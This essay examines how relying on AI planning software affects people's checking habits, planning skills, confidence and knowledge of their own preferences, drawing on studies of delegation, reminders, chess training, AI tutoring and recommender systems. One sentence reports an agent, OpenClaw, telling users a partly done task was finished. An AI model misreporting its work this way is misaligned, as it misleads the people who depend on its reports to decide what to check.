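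Skitka's experiment showed that having an aid reduces checking. It is weaker evidence that growing trust is the reason, because the students underestimated the aid's reliability and still missed events. They may have stopped looking because another task needed their attention. If so, a busy person using planning software would check less from the first week, even before coming to trust it.

Whether less practice makes people worse at planning is a question of skill loss, which has its own evidence. None of the experiments described here tested the last step, in which people who are out of practice rely more on the software. This step seems plausible, since people delegate other tasks they find hard, but someone who notices she can no longer draw up a budget might instead start doing it again. Nobody has followed the same people through the whole cycle, which would take months or years.

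Visible mistakes should slow the growth of reliance. Some OpenClaw users began checking the agent's work again after finding that it had reported a partly done task as finished. Ruth would probably do the same if her planner double-booked her. But it would be much harder for her to notice that the planner was leaving her too few evenings with friends, so her trust could keep growing.

### When it makes sense not to check

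Checking less may be sensible. If a planner rarely makes mistakes and those mistakes do little harm, reading every line wastes time that delegating was largely meant to save. On this view, researchers who plant errors in an experiment and count how many people miss them are treating a sensible habit as a failure.

A small calculation shows when this is right. Checking is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

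where *p* is the probability of a mistake, *d* is the probability that a check catches it, *L* is the loss if it slips through and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose that a check takes Ruth one minute, that she values her time at $30 an hour, so that *c* is 50 cents, and that she catches 80% of mistakes. Suppose also that her planner gets one calendar change in 50 wrong and one payment in 500. All these numbers are invented.

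| Item | Chance of a mistake | Loss if missed | Expected benefit of checking | Worth 50 cents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch with a colleague | 1 in 50 | $20 | $0.32 | No |
| Job interview | 1 in 50 | $2,000 | $32.00 | Yes |
| Monthly subscription | 1 in 500 | $12 | $0.02 | No |
| Rent | 1 in 500 | $1,500 | $2.40 | Yes |

Ruth can safely leave most of her calendar unchecked, because a mistake there usually means an apology and a new date. She should check an appointment only if missing it would cost her more than about $31. The planner makes fewer mistakes with money, so the threshold for payments is higher, about $310, but a single payment can be large enough to exceed it. If the bank would refund a wrong payment, the threshold applies only to whatever she wouldn't get back.

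It is worth checking a standing instruction more carefully than a single payment of the same size, because a mistake in it repeats. Ruth's automatic transfer to savings will be too large every payday until she notices. A few minutes spent checking the rule at the start would have covered all of those payments.

Skitka's results partly support the case for not checking, since the students with the aid did better overall. But at least in that experiment, they did not seem to make good use of the attention they saved by not monitoring. Their scores on the other main task, which used a joystick, were no better than those of students without the aid, and they found the session just as difficult.

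The calculation also assumes that a check usually works. In the currency errand, only 11% to 20% of the people who could not edit the plan distrusted it. If Ruth caught 15% of mistakes instead of 80%, checking the rent would have an expected benefit of 45 cents and would no longer be worth a minute of her time. So someone who has lost track of her finances may be right not to check. The loop could then continue even if Ruth decides sensibly at every step, because each check she skips leaves her knowing a little less and makes the next one less useful.

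She also has to know how often the planner makes mistakes. She can learn this from her own checks or from errors that come to light by themselves, but the second source leaves out the errors that only a check would catch. The rate can also change when a company replaces the model behind its product. If Ruth stopped checking in May because one payment in 500 was wrong, she could not know in October that the rate had become one in 50. At that rate, with her original skill at catching mistakes, any payment over about $31 would be worth checking. An occasional check can therefore be worthwhile even on items that aren't worth checking according to the table, because she can learn from it whether the table's numbers still hold.

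## Skill and knowledge after long reliance

Checking a budget takes some of the same skill as writing one. Someone who lets software write their budgets for ten years might lose that skill or never develop it, but AI planners are too new for anyone to know. Many couples have had a similar arrangement for decades, in which one partner handles the money and the other hardly thinks about it.

### When one partner handles the money

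Ward and Lynch's *On a Need-to-Know Basis* (2017) studied how this arrangement affects each partner's financial literacy. They interviewed roughly 275 people who were married, engaged or living with a partner, according to Eisenberg's *Dangers Spouses Face When They're Left Out of Money Decisions*. Participants said how long they had been together and how much of the financial responsibility they had, then answered 13 questions about money.

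Early in relationships, the partners who handled the money knew no more about it than those who didn't. Couples tend to give the job to whoever hates it least and does less of the other shared work, such as laundry, according to McCombs School of Business' *Is Your Partner Wrecking Your Financial Literacy?*, an article from Ward's university.

Among people with a lot of financial responsibility, those in longer relationships scored higher than those in new ones. In their summary, Ward and Lynch say only that people with little responsibility didn't gain, but Tharp, a finance professor who discussed the study for financial planners, describes a decline. People who shared the job equally gained a little. In a 2018 talk covered by Financial Advisor, a trade magazine, Lynch said that the differences between the groups were not significant in the first five years.

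Ward and Lynch compared different people at one time rather than following the same couples for decades. Someone who has been married for 40 years is also older than a newlywed, and the sample leaves out couples who divorced along the way. Another study found that neither partners swapping roles nor changes in the sample over time could explain the pattern. But Tharp points out that people who take over all the finances may still differ from people who share them, so the role itself may not be the cause.

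In one experiment, researchers gave people in new relationships false feedback about how much their partner knew about money and health. Those who believed their partner was good on health but bad with money learned and remembered more new financial information, even if they felt insecure about the subject. This is some evidence that people learn what they think they will need, but the experiment didn't test whether they forget what they already know.

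Ward and Lynch asked people in couples to make financial decisions alone, such as choosing a car loan or an investment fund. Partners with less responsibility for the couple's finances chose worse, even when they could read expert information first. The people who had left the most to their partner for the longest were the least likely to read it.

Ruth probably believes her planner knows more about money than she does, so she may have as little reason to learn as a spouse who leaves the finances to an expert partner. But spouses are only a rough guide to software. Tharp notes that the study didn't cover people who delegate to a financial adviser, and thinks some clients learn from their adviser while others stop paying attention. The same could be true of people who use planning software. The study's 13 questions measured general financial knowledge, so the results don't show whether the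 partner with less responsibility for the finances could still draw up a household budget.

The gap can close. Joanne Hsu, an economist at the Federal Reserve, found that many women who had left the finances to their husbands learned more about money as they approached the age at which they expected to be widowed, according to Financial Advisor. This fits the idea that people learn when they need to, but it also means they need to know in advance that they will have to take over.

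### Forgetting what is in the calendar

Psychologists have studied a simpler kind of delegation, called intention offloading, in which people use calendars, alarms and sticky notes to remember what they mean to do. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews the research, much of which uses a simple computer task. Participants drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, but have to remember to drag certain circles somewhere else, such as number 3 to the top. They can rely on memory or move the 3 next to the top edge at the start as a reminder.

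In one of the experiments, people forgot about 45% of the special circles when they relied on memory and about 5% when they used reminders. Reminders also help outside the laboratory. *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments* cites work by Fellers and colleagues in which people told to set reminders were more likely to complete future tasks on time.

People also tend to use reminders more than they should, at least in these experiments. Suppose someone remembers 55% of the circles unaided and all of them with reminders. If she earns 10 points for each circle she remembers unaided, she can expect 5.5 points per circle. She should therefore use reminders if they earn her 6 points per circle, but rely on memory if they earn her only 5. Many participants choose reminders even when memory would earn more. They underestimate their memory, dislike the mental effort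 and tend to stick with whichever method they used before. Paying them for good performance reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

This overuse has little effect on the score. Someone who takes 5 points instead of an expected 5.5 loses half a point. The researchers also decided how many points people gave up by using a reminder. In daily life, setting a phone alert takes a few seconds, so using many of them may be sensible.

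People mainly lose information when their reminders disappear. In one experiment, people who had used reminders earlier remembered just as well without them, at least in the short term, as people who hadn't. In another, people were much more likely to set reminders for the intentions that would earn them the most money. Gilbert and colleagues point out that if those reminders fail, people may have only the unimportant things left in memory. If Ruth's phone dies on Thursday, she might remember to buy light bulbs but forget her flight, even though her memory is as good as ever.

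Gilbert and colleagues consider fears of long-term mental decline overstated because they rest on short-term evidence. The criticism is fair, but the same evidence can't show that ten years of reminders are harmless. Their stronger argument is that an older adult who avoids reminders to keep her memory in shape gives up a very effective tool and may forget her medication.

A calendar reminds Ruth of a decision she has already made, whereas a planner may also make the decision. Research on reminders is therefore a reasonable guide to the effects of having software remember her insurance bill, but a poor one for having it decide how much she should spend on restaurants.

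### Twelve weeks of chess

Chess is somewhat closer to planning than remembering circles is, because players choose between courses of action several steps ahead. In their 2025 paper, *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*, Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani used chess to test how AI help affects learning over three months.

*Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026) describes a study of 216 chess club members who had trained for at least a year, about half of them 18 or younger. For 12 weeks, alongside their usual coaching, they practised at home on an app that adjusted its chess engine to each student's level. They could earn up to $150 in bonuses.

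*AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's web page, describes the two versions of the app. In both, the software alerted students when a position contained an important opportunity, without showing them the move. After they moved, it either confirmed that they had found the best move or showed and explained the one they had missed. One randomly chosen group could also press a button at any time to see the best move.

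After 12 weeks, the students with the button had improved by 30% and the others by 64%. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis reports that students with the button played better during training but substantially worse when tested without help. They asked for about five moves per game in the first week and about eleven by the last. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that the performance gap remained when the researchers retested students weeks after training ended.

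Asking for help harmed students' learning when the problem was difficult but within their ability. It made little difference on very easy or very hard positions. More motivated students were harmed less, but they still learned less with the help button than without it. Stronger players were harmed no less than beginners.

Students knew that they were relying on the button too much. One told the researchers that using it "won't win me games against humans later on". When asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of the students who had used the version with the button chose training without tips, the most common choice.

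The button also discouraged practice, since students who had it played 24% fewer training games. If improvement were roughly proportional to the number of games, that drop would have reduced a gain of 64% to about 49%. Less practice would then explain a little under half of the gap, and learning less in each game would explain the rest. Both effects matter for planning software, because someone who finds budgeting less satisfying with a planner may also think about her budget less often.

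This experiment shows that people learned chess more slowly when they could get the answer whenever they liked than when they got hints and feedback. It did not test whether AI makes people worse at chess, because both groups had AI help. Both groups improved, and Glessmer notes that they improved more than students who had stayed out of the study, though those students may have been less keen.

Most people who use a planner just want a plan, so they would have even less reason to hold back from asking for the answer than the chess students, who wanted to get better at chess. But Ruth has known how to make a budget for years, and an experiment on people who are still learning can't show how quickly she would lose that ability.

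### Fractions, essays and exams

Much shorter use of AI can affect how people perform immediately afterwards. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,222 adults. In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The chatbot already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. The chatbot group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the other group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

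The researchers acknowledge a flaw in how they screened people for the first experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass by copying the chatbot's answers. In the second experiment, they screened people with a test before the chatbot appeared. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping could easily have been due to chance.

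People who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. People chose how to use the chatbot, so other differences between them could explain the gap, although the groups had done about equally well on the initial test.

The people who worked alone had also just practised on 11 similar problems, so the gap may reflect the practice the others missed by copying rather than the loss of a skill they already had. Glessmer also objects that participants received the same pay however they performed, so someone who had typed "answer?" for ten minutes had little reason to start doing fractions in their head. Glessmer doubts that the effect would last beyond the session.

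AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, with or without AI. Students with access to AI then did better on a test taken without it, apparently in part because they spent less time writing and more time reading. A smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who had used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had let it write for them.

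The longest AI study comes from schools. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, a 2026 working paper by David Stromberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils over 30 months, PPC Land reports. Six months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%, according to The Decoder. They also spent 45 minutes on each assignment, down from 64. A similar fall in entrance exam scores took about two years to appear in full. The study relied on pupils to report when they had started using AI, and it wasn't randomised, so some may have turned to AI because they were already falling behind. If the result is right, though, a trial of a few weeks could miss much of the damage.

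None of this work tested whether people get worse at planning their time or money. No experiment appears to have had people use a scheduling or budgeting assistant for months and then plan without it. Evidence on adults is thin in general, and *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) calls for studies that follow adults and professionals over time. For anyone in Ruth's position, I can only guess. A person who has never budgeted will probably learn less if software gives her finished budgets, but how much an experienced budgeter would forget is unknown.

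### Overrating the result and doubting oneself

Someone whose skill is slipping might not notice, because her results still look good. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, describes a study in which 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. WBUR (2026) reports that people with AI scored about three points higher than people without it, but overestimated their scores by about four points on average. According to Aalto University, the researchers offered extra pay for accurate estimates, so carelessness is probably not the whole explanation.

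Participants were judging how well they had done with the AI's help, which people may confuse with how well they would do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment on logic puzzles, people consistently performed better with AI than after it was removed. This suggests that Ruth would overestimate her own planning if she judged it by a year of balanced budgets. Similarly, in a high-school maths trial described by PsyPost, students who had practised with an unrestricted chatbot did worse than their classmates on an exam without it, yet felt they had learned just as much.

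Sarah Baldeo of Middlesex University studied 1,923 working adults in the US and Canada who used AI for ten simulated work tasks. These included prioritising competing projects, AfroTech reports, so they were closer to planning than fractions or chess. Six in ten participants said the AI "did most of the thinking", according to The Star's *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (2026). Participants reported less confidence in their independent reasoning, but those who challenged or added to the AI's output felt more confident.

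The participants in this study came partly from LinkedIn and professional networks, and Baldeo runs the firm that publicised it, ID Quotient Advisory Group (2026). The findings are also correlations, and they may arise because people who already doubt themselves accept more of what the AI gives them. Research on reminders supports this explanation. In one experiment that Gilbert and colleagues review, some people heard encouraging feedback about their memory and others heard discouraging feedback about the same level of performance. Those who became more confident used fewer reminders, although their memory was no better.

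Passively accepting AI output can also change how people feel about their work. In an experiment with 269 professionals, described in beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*, some people copied AI-generated text and others worked on the text with the AI. Penn State reports that copying reduced people's sense of owning the result by nearly 20%, and that how people used AI affected their confidence in doing the work without it. So low confidence may lead people to accept more from the software, which may lower their confidence further. This could also drive the feedback loop in which people who plan less come to rely more on the planner, even if their ability hasn't changed.

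AI makes people overestimate themselves in some studies and doubt themselves in others. These findings are compatible, because a person can overrate a plan she made with software and still doubt that she could make one alone. Suppose Ruth keeps her planner's budgets in seven months out of twelve and would keep her own in five. She might believe that she keeps the planner's budgets in eleven months and would keep her own in three. Both mistakes would make her more inclined to delegate.

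Low confidence might also be accurate. If Ruth's own budgets really would work in only three months, she has lost some skill but knows it. Baldeo's participants reported how confident they felt, which doesn't show whether their confidence matched their skill.

Working without the tool is one way to find out. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) gives examples of people who played the board game Othello with an AI assistant and then without it. One player's messages to the assistant consisted of "[W]here?!" followed by "now?" four times. The paper lists four players' ratings of their own success on a scale from 1 to 7. After they lost the assistant, two players' ratings fell from 6 to 1 and from 7 to 2, one stayed at 7, and one rose from 2 to 5. Four players are too few to establish a pattern, but the two large drops suggest that playing alone can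 be an unpleasant surprise.

### When losing the skill matters

Few people mind that they can no longer do long division. One could argue that losing the ability to plan likewise matters only if the software might fail, if the person has to judge its output, or if she values the skill for its own sake. On this view, if none of these applies, Ruth could forget how to budget without losing control of her life.

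Planning software can certainly become unavailable. A company might raise the price or withdraw the product, and someone who loses her job might cancel a $100 subscription in the month when her budget most needs redoing. Whether it is worth staying in practice depends on how hard it would be to start again. Suppose Ruth could keep her skill by making her own budget for half an hour a month. At $30 an hour, that costs her $180 a year. Suppose also that she has a 10% chance each year of losing the planner, and that relearning would take her 20 hours, worth $600. Staying in practice then pays for itself only if she would also make more than $1,200 worth of mistakes while relearning:

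0.1 × ($600 + $1,200) = $180

All these numbers are invented, but they show that the answer can differ between tasks. Most people could relearn to keep their own calendar in an afternoon, so they would gain little by practising. Managing a pension is harder to relearn, and mistakes can cost far more than $1,200.

Tharp argues that a widow who knows little about money may be fine if she knows where to get help and is confident enough to ask for it. He thinks having such a plan may matter more than how much she knows. This is a good argument against expecting both partners to become experts. But in Ward and Lynch's last studies, the people who had delegated most were the least likely to read the expert information in front of them. They might also struggle to tell a good adviser or planner from a bad one.

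The need to judge the planner's output is harder to avoid, because it arises even when the software is working normally. Ruth needed only a rough idea of her restaurant spending to catch the inflated savings figure. A person might therefore safely forget how to build a budget spreadsheet, as long as they can still tell whether the totals make sense. No study has tested whether people who stop making budgets keep that ability.

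The user's knowledge also affects the plans the software produces, which the argument leaves out. In the simulations in *AI Financial Advice*, prompts from people who knew less about money led to less wealth. If years of delegation leave someone knowing less about money, she may ask worse questions and get worse plans, even from software that never fails. The effect is modest, and a planner that asks for missing information might remove most of it.

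People differ in how much they value planning for its own sake. One chess student said, "I want to think for myself, not use the button", and many people similarly enjoy planning a holiday. Far fewer enjoy working out which insurance bill is due in March, and someone who finds that tedious loses nothing she values if she forgets how to do it.

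## How choosing teaches people what they want

Planning a week also means choosing between ways to spend it, and Ruth may need to make some of those choices herself to find out what she wants. Her bank records don't show why she eats out so often, and she may not be sure either. If she normally learns this by deciding each evening whether to go, software that decides for her could plan a sensible week but leave her knowing less about what she likes.

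There are three main accounts of how choosing teaches people what they want. People may discover their tastes by trying things, infer them from what they freely do, or partly form them by choosing. All three could be true at once, but each implies that Ruth loses something different when a planner chooses for her.

### Trying things

According to the preference discovery account, people have stable tastes but learn them only through experience. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) tested how complete this learning is by having 646 Americans spend a small budget on invented fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Each fruit had a fixed value for each player, between 50 and 80 points, which the researchers later converted into money. Players could always buy bread, worth 65 points, instead. They began with a guess of each fruit's value that was wrong by a random amount, and buying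 one unit revealed the true value.

By the end of the longer game, players had tried about 87% of the goods on average, but only half of them had tried everything. Three-quarters bought nothing new in the last five rounds. Their remaining mistakes tended to be underestimates, because players bought the fruits they overrated and learned their real value, but left alone the ones they underrated. In the final round, players undervalued the fruits they hadn't tried by about 15 points on average. A third of players had tried every fruit they thought was better than bread but had missed at least one that really was better.

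The game assumes that tastes exist beforehand and that one bite reveals them, so it can't test either assumption. It shows how someone's choices can become steady before she knows what she likes. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) reaches the same conclusion mathematically, and adds that people who are impatient, cautious or poor are less likely to learn their tastes. A planner that treats Ruth's steady habits as her preferences may be copying guesses she made years ago.

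An example with invented numbers shows why people might stop exploring too soon. Ruth's Wednesday gym session is worth 65 points to her. A pottery class is equally likely to be worth 45 or 75, so her best guess is 60. She loses five points on average by trying it once. But if it turns out to be worth 75, she gains ten points every Wednesday afterwards, so the expected gain is five points for each later Wednesday. She should try pottery if she has at least two Wednesdays left after the trial, but if she only ever thinks about the coming one, she will always go to the gym.

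If this account is right, Ruth loses nothing just because the planner picked the class, since she finds out whether she likes pottery either way. She might even learn more if the planner sends her to things she wouldn't have tried, but there is a risk that it never will. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) discusses a proposal that AI assistants should avoid surprising their users, though they may suggest something new if they ask first. Avoiding surprises is sensible for payments, but it would keep sending Ruth to the gym instead of to new activities.

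### Watching what one does

The social psychologist Daryl Bem argued in *Self-Perception Theory* (1972) that people partly infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, as an observer would, especially when their feelings are weak or unclear. If Ruth keeps turning down dinners to study Italian, she may conclude that Italian matters to her more than she had thought. The inference works only if she acted freely. Someone paid to praise a product learns little about her own opinion of it by doing so.

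The economists Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec took this further in *Self-Signaling and Diagnostic Utility in Everyday Decision Making* (2003). They proposed that people choose partly for the good news that a choice gives them about themselves:

total utility = outcome utility + diagnostic utility

A choice can give a person outcome utility, which is what she gets from the choice itself, and diagnostic utility, which is the pleasure or discomfort she feels at what the choice suggests about her character.

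Suppose Ruth thinks she is equally likely to be careful or careless with money. She believes that careful people transfer money to savings by hand in 80% of months and careless people in 20%. If she makes the transfer in May, she should become 80% confident that she is careful. She would learn nothing about herself from an automatic transfer that month, because the money would have moved whichever type she was. Setting up the automatic transfer was evidence that she is careful, but only once. But if she makes transfers by hand partly to feel careful, she should treat them as weaker evidence.

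On this account, Ruth loses information about what she wants whenever the planner acts alone, even if she likes the result. She keeps some of that information if she has to approve each action, but not much if she approves everything.

### Making up one's mind

Choosing may also change what people like. In *Action and Valence Modulate Choice and Choice-Induced Preference Change*, Koster, Duzel and Dolan (2015) had people rate unfamiliar photographs, choose between them and rate them again. Ratings rose for the photographs people chose and fell for the ones they rejected.

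Comparing ratings before and after a choice isn't enough to show that choosing changed them. If someone gives two photographs the same score and then picks one, she probably liked it slightly more all along, so she might score it higher the second time even if choosing had no effect. Koster and colleagues therefore compared the results with a condition in which people chose only after the second rating.

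If preferences form in this way, the planner can't discover all of them in advance, because some don't exist yet. Choosing pottery over the gym might make Ruth fonder of pottery, and that might not happen if the software books the class for her. But the effect on photographs may not extend to how people spend their evenings, because they can draw on many hours of experience as well as the original choice.

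Accepting a plan without objecting may have some effect on what a person wants. Participants in the photograph experiment sometimes chose by doing nothing. Whether they acted influenced their later ratings of the pictures, and this influence differed between appealing and unappealing ones. But they knew that doing nothing counted as a choice, whereas Ruth may not notice that the planner had considered an alternative.

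### What free choice distorts

Choosing freely can also bias what people learn. In *Information about action outcomes differentially affects learning from self-determined versus imposed choices* (2020), Chambon, Théro and colleagues report four experiments in which people sometimes chose freely and sometimes had to take the option the researchers picked. About 100 people took part, according to *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020), a summary from the École normale supérieure in Paris. Participants gave more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones after free choices, but weighted both equally after imposed choices.

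Researchers usually model this kind of learning with the rule

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (outcome − old estimate)

where *α*, the learning rate, is how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose Ruth picks a restaurant that is worth 8 points to her on good nights and 2 on bad ones, and that both are equally common. If *α* is the same for good and bad surprises, her estimate will hover around the true average of 5. If *α* is 0.4 for good surprises and 0.2 for bad ones, it will hover around 6. She might then keep going there although a place across the street would give her 5.5. Had the planner booked the same dinners, she would have judged the restaurant more accurately.

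The bias may still be useful. In Chambon and colleagues' computer simulations, it made artificial players perform better and more consistently, so favoring their own choices could help people stick with good options. It seems less helpful after a mistake. *Social Learning as a Way to Overcome Choice-Induced Preferences?*, which covers humans and rhesus macaques, reports that people learn much more easily from a single bad outcome when someone else made the choice than when they made it themselves, and attributes the difference mainly to the act of choosing. Ruth might therefore drop a dull pottery class sooner if the planner had chosen it.

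The size of the bias is uncertain, because people also tend to repeat a choice whatever its outcome, and in a statistical model this can look like extra learning from good news. In *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran simulated players who repeated their choices but learned equally from good and bad outcomes. The usual analysis still found a bias in nearly all of the ten experimental designs. When they reanalysed the real data with a stricter test, some of the published biases disappeared, but others remained, as did the overall effect across studies. The same tendency is a problem for planning software that learns from records, because Ruth's tenth visit to a restaurant might be only a habit.

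Free choice seems to have a more straightforward benefit for memory. *A common mechanism underlying choices influence on preference and memory* (2020) cites several experiments in which people who chose what to learn picked it up faster and remembered it better. Zhang, van Lieshout and Bekkering (2026), in *Autonomy in learning*, report that the benefit depends on how predictable the outcome of the choice is. If the effect extends to daily life, Ruth may better remember an evening she chose than one her software scheduled, and so have more memories to draw on when she next wonders what she enjoys.

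All of this evidence comes from small laboratory tasks. In the learning experiments, people were finding out which option paid more. Nobody has tested whether the same bias affects someone learning how much she enjoys her friends' company.

### When software predicts a taste

Recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or products, are closer to a planner. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), by Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues, tested whether a displayed prediction changes how people rate something they have just experienced. In three laboratory experiments, people saw ratings that supposedly predicted how much they would like a television programme or a joke, but the researchers had raised or lowered some of them. People's own ratings moved towards the prediction, and moved further the more the researchers had changed the prediction. The effect also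 depended on how reliable people thought the system was.

Showing people predicted ratings can make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose Ruth would have given a film three stars, but she sees a prediction of four and gives it 3.3. The software records an error of 0.7 stars instead of a full star, and overestimates how much she liked the film. If she later looks up her own ratings, she may overestimate it too. The experiments don't show whether the prediction changed people's enjoyment or only the number they reported.

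Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, studied real choices over six months on MovieLens, a non-commercial website that recommends films but doesn't show them. For each of about 1,000 users, they took the 750 unseen films that the site predicted the person would like most and randomly divided them into three equal groups. The site could recommend films from only one of these groups. Films in the second group appeared only in surveys, which asked users how much they expected to like each film and how sure they were, and so reminded them that it existed. Films in the third group appeared in neither the recommendations nor the surveys.

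The table covers films that appeared in a survey or recommendation, together with closely matched films from the other groups.

| Group of films | Users who watched a given film | Users who opened its details page |
|---|---|---|
| Neither surveyed nor recommended | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Surveyed only | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Eligible for recommendation | 3.2% | 5.6% |

Recommendations therefore did far more than remind people that a film existed, but they had little direct effect on beliefs. On average, they didn't detectably change how sure people were or bring their expectations closer to the site's prediction. The least certain users' expectations moved about a twentieth of a star towards it. Opening the details page was associated with a larger shift, about a fifth of a star, but users chose which pages to open, so the page may not have caused the shift. Both figures leave out people who watched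 the film before the next survey, who may have been the most persuaded by a recommendation. A revised version, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Goncalves and colleagues, 2024), concludes that information matters more than reminders and that it most influences less experienced consumers.

Users were more certain about a film if they had already watched similar ones, but not if the site had only recommended similar ones. This fits the idea that people learn their tastes by trying things. It is only a correlation, though, and someone may watch many thrillers because she already knew she liked them. If experience is what matters, a recommender can still help people learn by getting them to watch something. The danger is that it keeps them to a narrow range, which a company might prefer if that range is more profitable.

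Bart Knijnenburg and colleagues argued in *Recommender Systems for Self-Actualization* (2016) that recommenders should help people develop and understand their tastes as well as find something to watch. A system might list items it expects the user to hate, items that divide opinion, or items it can't make a prediction about. A planner could similarly keep one evening a month for an activity that Ruth may or may not like. She would have some bad evenings, and pottery would be worth the risk only if she had time to go back. The proposal also assumes that people want to explore, but someone choosing a film at ten at night may just want a good one.

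### Asking a chatbot what to do

People also ask chatbots subjective questions about their own lives. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, September 2026), a study of how people ask these questions, distinguishes asking a chatbot for an answer from asking for help in reaching one. A user who writes "What should my fitness goals be?" wants the chatbot to decide, while one who asks for ways to identify fitness goals still has to choose.

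Fifty-two people in the US donated their ChatGPT or Claude histories for analysis. All regularly used a chatbot for personal matters and had held more than 50 conversations. The histories contained 140,834 messages, sent between December 2022 and August 2026. A language model sorted the messages into eight types of personal request, four for a verdict and four for help, and set aside everything else. Before seeing the results, participants said which types of request they made and ranked them by frequency.

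Only 12 of the 52 people correctly named the type of request they made most often. As a group, they ranked asking the chatbot to make a decision third, but it came first in the records. They ranked asking it to lay out different perspectives on a judgement second, but it came second to last. When one of a person's three most common types of request sought a verdict, that person had ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for types that sought help.

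Among personal questions, the odds that a given person's message asked the chatbot for a verdict rose by about 40% a year. Such requests did not clearly increase as a share of all messages, partly because people less often asked the chatbot to write personal messages for them.

After seeing charts of their own AI use, participants rated statements about the report from 1 to 7. The average was 5.3 for being surprised by parts of it and 6.1 for having learned something new. In written comments, 35 people expressed surprise. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Asked how their use of AI compared with their ideal, 23 said they used it too much, 25 about the right amount and 4 too little. Asked to describe one change they would make, 19 said they would ask for fewer verdicts and 7 wanted to use AI more.

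Nobody checked whether they kept to these intentions. The sample was also small and unusual, since most of the 139 people who qualified never completed the study. The charts labelled the two styles "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and some people may have felt they ought to prefer the second, although the researchers tried not to suggest that either was bad. The software's labels matched those of human annotators a little under three-quarters of the time, so some of the surprise may have come from classification errors, though 51 of the 52 accepted the analysis as accurate.

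People may ask a chatbot for verdicts more readily than they would ask another person. In one experiment, 520 people discussed a personal decision with a language model labelled either as an AI or as a human. They asked for a verdict in 20% of messages to the "AI" and 11% of messages to the "human". The models had different instructions in the two conditions, so the label may not explain the whole gap.

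The study found that people misjudged their own behaviour and that software gave them a more accurate picture of it. It did not measure whether asking for verdicts leaves people knowing less about what they want.

### When the record is right

People are often poor judges of what they want, and choosing for themselves doesn't reliably fix this. In the fruit game, many players stopped exploring before trying some of the good options. Participants in Chambon and colleagues' experiments gave too much credit to options they had picked themselves. Delaney and colleagues also cite research showing that people fail to predict changes in their tastes and make systematic errors when predicting how happy they will be. If Ruth says she loves big parties but has left the last nine within an hour, her calendar and location history may be a better guide to what she likes than her opinion.

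Bem's theory strengthens this argument. If people learn about themselves partly by observing their behaviour, software can learn about them from that behaviour too, with a more complete record and less bias towards a flattering answer. It can also draw on other people's experience. *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2025) reports a large online experiment on ratings and recommendations. Ordinary ratings helped people choose when they agreed on which products were better. They didn't help people find products that suited them when tastes differed, but an algorithm's recommendations did.

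A planner can help people learn what they want even when its proposals are wrong. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's feelings about the result of a coin flip reflected what they had already wanted. Similarly, if Ruth is disappointed to see the gym in her calendar on Wednesday, she learns something about what she wants, provided she sees the proposal in time to react. Cheng and colleagues also cite a study in which people found it useful to reflect on an AI system's inferences about them, whether or not the inferences were accurate.

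People are better at some of these judgements than others. Delaney and colleagues note evidence that people predict their enjoyment fairly well when an experience is familiar and immediate. On MovieLens, the ratings that experienced raters expected to give matched, on average, the ratings they gave after watching, and their predictions were further off when they said they were less sure. Ruth can probably predict whether she will enjoy dinner with an old friend much better than whether she will enjoy pottery or a job in Milan.

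It is uncertain how well software can fill these gaps. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a language model answer survey questions as each person would. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as the people themselves did when they answered again two weeks later. If someone gives the same answer 80% of the time, the model would be right about 68% of the time. That is impressive for a two-hour interview, but much of the accuracy may come from knowing what people of a similar background tend to say.

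Peng, Toubia and colleagues found a weaker result in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), which compared people with language-model copies of them across 19 new studies. The correlation between a person's answers and the copy's was only about 0.2 on average. Detailed personal data helped the models predict how people differed from one another but barely improved predictions of a particular person's exact answers. Both papers used older models, and current ones may do better. Survey answers also differ from the choices in a calendar or a bank account, where a planner would have years of records.

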